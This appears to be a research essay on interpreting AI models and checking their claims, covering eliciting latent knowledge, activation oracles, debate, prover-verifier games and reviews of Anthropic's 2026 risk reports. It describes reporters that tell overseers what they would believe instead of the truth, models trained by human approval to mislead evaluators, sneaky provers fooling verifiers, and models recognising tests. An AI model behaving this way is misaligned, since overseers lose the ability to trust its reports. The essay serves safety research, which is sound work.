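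Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and people would approve it because the predicted view would look perfect. But the predictor could hardly have predicted that view correctly without representing the tampering somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge, and they want to uncover it by asking questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

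To get answers, developers add a reporter, an extra piece of network that reads the predictor's internal computation, and train it on cases simple enough for people to know what happened. A direct translator, which reports the diamond's location as the predictor represents it, would do as well in this training as a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the video would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
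|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first two cases correctly, but the reporters agree on them, so training favors neither. The reporters differ in the last case, but a person would label it incorrectly. Labeling mistakes make the problem worse because they favor the human simulator. If people mislabel one training case in a hundred, the human simulator copies the mistakes and scores 100%, while the direct translator scores 99%.

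The same thing could happen to verbalizers. Early training on another model's guesses comes close to training a natural language autoencoder to simulate an informed reader. Šekrst and Geld argue that a false interpretation can survive the later training on reconstruction.

### Attempts to separate the two reporters

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game in which one player proposes a training method and another tries to describe a plausible case where it would produce a bad reporter. One such case is enough to reject the method, even though it might still work on most real networks. They chose this severe standard because they fear that methods suited to human-level AI could fail soon after AI surpasses people, when there may be little time to find new ones.

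Better training data would help a reporter catch only the attacks that people can think of. A person could operate the vault and try to fool a second person who watches the video. The operator knows what really happened, so the operator's labels would be right even where the observer's were wrong. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one that the observer overlooks. The observer will miss the attack, and so will a reporter that imitates the observer. A reporter trained on the operator's labels could learn to check all hundred weaknesses. It would then pass every test that a human operator could set, but still miss an attack based on physics that no person knows.

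AI assistants could teach people that physics first. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that this works perfectly, including methods such as debate that are meant to keep the assistants honest. Even so, they think that with a realistic amount of computing, the predictor could still learn things that the assistants never explain, because training a network to predict something may take much less computing than training one that can explain it. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take far less computing to train than one that can tell a biologist why a particular protein folds as it does.

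A more speculative proposal is to search directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them make the best predictions. But the best picture might describe only atoms and have no concept of a diamond. Someone who adopted it would predict the video very well without knowing how to answer the question about the pedestal.

Other proposals keep the data and add a penalty that should fall more heavily on the human simulator:

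| What the training penalises | Why this should hurt the human simulator | How a bad reporter could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It needs a complete model of how people think, while a translator needs only a kind of dictionary | If the predictor is large enough, the dictionary becomes more complex than the model of a person |
| Computing time | It has to reason as a person would, while a translator can reuse the predictor's work | Human reasoning about the training cases may be cheap to copy |
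| Use of the last stages of the predictor's computation | It needs the finished video, while a translator can stop once the predictor has represented the theft | The predictor may establish that nobody will notice a theft before it establishes whether one happens |
| Working with many different predictors | It reads only the predicted video, so it works with almost any predictor | It can memorise one predictor and give nonsense answers with all others |
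| Inconsistency between similar cases | It reports visible tampering but not an almost identical case that people can't see | It can learn which answers will pass the consistency checks that people use |

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also describes rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same, even if the truth differs. But a bad reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the stories that a person would find consistent with the video. Its answers would then vary without being more accurate.

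None of these counterexamples shows that a method would fail in practice. The counterexample to penalising computing time is the least conclusive, and Christiano and colleagues left open the possibility that a clever set of training cases might give the direct translator a lasting advantage. In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that the problem has a solution that works in the worst case.

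Experiments on real models have been more encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained simple classifiers on the models' activations in prompts without "Bob" and tested them on prompts with it. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, measured by how well it separated true statements from false ones. It recovered 75% when the questions were also harder than those used to train the classifiers. These models could evidently represent an answer other than the one they gave. But the researchers knew every correct answer, so the study does not cover knowledge that people lack.

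### Secrets that only the activations hold

Models with planted secrets can stop the regress for some questions, because people know the answer independently of the interpreter. The game of Taboo is a particularly clean example. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) uses it to test whether an oracle's confidence indicates when its answer is right.

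Each target model had 20 copies, each with a different secret word. The oracle received the model's activations on a prompt such as "Hint me", but none of the text. Without the activations, its input would be identical for all 20 words, so it could be right at most one time in twenty. Each combination of word, prompt and question was one test, giving 6,000 tests per oracle and method. The four oracles worked with models of 8 to 27 billion weights.

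An oracle is well calibrated if its answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure this, the researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence:

*calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |share correct − average confidence|*

Suppose an oracle gives half of its answers a confidence of 90%, and 70% of those are right. It gives the other half a confidence of 30%, and 30% of those are right. The error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1. An oracle could get a low error by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence, but then its confidence would be useless for choosing between answers. The researchers therefore also measured how often a random correct answer had a higher confidence than a random wrong one. A score of 0.5 on this measure is no better than chance.

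These are the ranges across the four oracles:

| Source of the confidence | Correct answers | Calibration error | Correct answer ranked above a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| The probability it gives to the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| The probability it gives to the answer it wrote | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
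| Agreement among 20 answers at a standard setting | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Comparison of all 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The confidence scores that oracles wrote were useless for judging whether their answers were right. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another was more confident on average when it was wrong. In one pair of cases where the secret was "blue", an oracle wrote 100% confidence for both a right and a wrong answer. When the researchers sampled 20 answers instead, the agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. The oracle's internal probabilities therefore give information about its reliability that its written confidence doesn't.

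The oracle was right much more often when it could choose only among the 20 words. In free text, its wrong answers were mostly words such as "secret" and "password", which had taken probability away from the real secret. When it chose from the list, at least 90% of the more confident half of its answers were right.

However, someone looking for a hidden motive has no list of 20 possible motives. Torrielli and colleagues say the hardest and most important case is the one without a list or labelled examples. They recommend asking repeatedly and starting with the most frequent answers. This helps decide what to investigate, but it doesn't give a trustworthy probability that an answer is correct.

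As in the search for the planted motive, the choice of layer also helped. For three of the oracles, the researchers chose the layer where accuracy on the known secrets was highest. For one, accuracy was 41% at that layer and 6% at another. An auditor could plant secrets in a copy of the model to find the right layer, but a word from a guessing game may be stored quite differently from a motive that emerged in ordinary training.

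### Several interpreters with the same blind spot

Asking one oracle twenty times doesn't remove errors that it makes every time, so the natural next step is to compare several interpreters.

Suppose three AI interpreters each miss a hidden motive in 10% of models. If their failures are independent, all three will miss it in one model in a thousand. But if 8% of models hide the motive in a way that defeats all three, they will miss it together in at least 80 models in a thousand. Someone who sees only the three matching reports can't tell whether the interpreters' failures are independent.

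Language models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Most current models learn from similar text, and developers often train one model on another's output. In the vault, any number of reporters trained on the same human labels could agree that the fake diamond is real.

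Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they would fail for different reasons. The verbalizer's account of the rigged calculator was more credible because a separate method for tracing features supported it, and the explanation of the Russian replies was more credible because researchers found the faulty training data. Agreement from a second verbalizer trained the same way would have added much less in either case.

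Many interpreters are also not fully independent of the target. The oracles in the Taboo tests share all their weights with the target model except for two small sets of adjustments. A copy can interpret the target's activations easily, but if the target had learned to conceal something, the copy might have the same tendency. A developer might prefer to use an older, weaker model that people have more reason to trust. Using a different model is at least possible, since Zhao and colleagues' method worked on activations from a larger model made by another company.

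But a weaker model may miss what a stronger one can hide. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested weaker models as overseers of stronger ones in four games, measuring ability on a scale like chess ratings. When the stronger model was 400 points ahead, the overseer succeeded about 52% of the time in debate, but only 9% to 14% of the time in the other three games. In one of those, the overseer had to find a flaw that the stronger model had planted in computer code. The higher rate in debate suggests that the rules of the exchange can partly make up for the gap in ability.

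### Making a strong model's claims easier to check

In debate, two strong models argue for different answers in front of a weaker judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute.

Suppose a model claims that 1,024 numbers add up to a certain total, and the judge has time to check only a few small sums. The model has to state a total for each half of the list. If the overall total is wrong, either the two halves don't add up to it, which the judge can see, or at least one half is wrong too. The opponent picks a wrong half, and the model splits it again. After ten rounds a single number is left, and the judge looks it up in the list. An honest opponent can always trace a wrong total to a step the judge can check.

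In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues gave two debaters a story that the judge could not read. The debaters could quote from it, and a program marked the genuine quotations. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88% and that of model judges from 48% to 76%. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also found that debate helped when the debaters had a text the judge lacked. The results were mixed on tasks where the debaters had no extra information.

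Interpretability resembles the favourable case, since the debaters could examine activations that mean nothing to the judge. But the judge would need evidence as reliable as a verified quotation. An experiment could provide it. If one debater claims that an activation represents a reward, the other could demand that researchers change the activation and see what the model does. Some claims would be harder to settle, as the disputes over the edited descriptions show.

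Long arguments cause a further problem because an honest debater can know that the conclusion is false without being able to find the false step. Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges, and asserts that no range contains a factor. The opponent can learn from a standard test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't show which range contains a factor. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras let the opponent assign a probability to each step without having to find the flaw. They prove that an honest debater can win under these rules without needing much more computation than a dishonest one, as long as the argument doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities.

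Developers can also train a model to write so that a weaker model can check its work. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues had a strong model, the prover, solve school mathematics problems in two roles. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced a much smaller model, the verifier, and in the sneaky role, it earned them for wrong solutions that did so. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and the researchers repeated the cycle.

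Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with little time also got better at judging the helpful solutions. When the researchers trained the prover only to be correct, its solutions became harder for people to check. But the prover trained to be checkable gained only about half as much accuracy as the one trained only to be correct.

One model might find the answer while another is trained to rewrite it for checking, which would reduce this drawback. That is fine for a mathematical solution, but an explanation of a network has to be faithful to what the network computes. The researchers also needed an answer key to reward the right solutions, and there is no such key for a model's motives.

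### Explanations that persuade people

A person at the end of this chain may add errors instead of catching them. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation when it came with an explanation, whether or not the recommendation was right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even though the answers were no more accurate. A verbalizer that writes several fluent paragraphs for each activation could easily have the same effect.

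Training on human approval can make this worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that it made models better at convincing people but not at the tasks. Evaluators with a few minutes per answer accepted wrong answers more often after this training, by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 for programming problems. The models didn't need a plan to deceive anyone, because training rewarded whatever people approved. An interpreter model trained on readers' ratings would be rewarded in the same way, and its ratings would rise while its explanations got worse.

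Kim and colleagues expect a deceptive model to have trouble staying consistent, so long questioning may help a little even without changes inside the network. But people would have to look for contradictions, and they are less likely to do so when an explanation is convincing.

### Asking only whether a model is safe to release

The diamond's owner can reject a plan without understanding the vault or how the theft would work, as long as a reliable reporter answers that the diamond would be gone. Similarly, a developer might settle for a dependable answer to a narrow question, such as whether releasing a model is likely to cause a catastrophe.

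Companies already have to judge whether their models can be trusted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the part about misaligned models into eight claims. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that unknown misalignment affecting everything they do is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. People can dispute each claim separately, which is an advantage over a single verdict. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It includes a review of the assessment by Claude, so the question of whether to trust an AI's explanation also arises within the safety argument.

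Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

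Jurkovic and colleagues also had limited evidence. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, a conclusion that readers of the public report could not have reached themselves.

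METR had reached a similar position earlier in the year in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. It relied partly on people having already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is reasonable evidence about a model in use but isn't available before release.

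More access doesn't necessarily settle a narrow question either. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up its research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but disagreed about Anthropic's early warning threshold, which METR thought it plausible the models had already crossed.

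An argument that relies on a model's limited capabilities also gets weaker with every new model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden motive, a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.05%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 2.5%. To bring it back down, developers would need much better safeguards or much stronger evidence that the motive isn't there. Interpreter models might one day provide that evidence, but METR's agreement in October did not depend on it.
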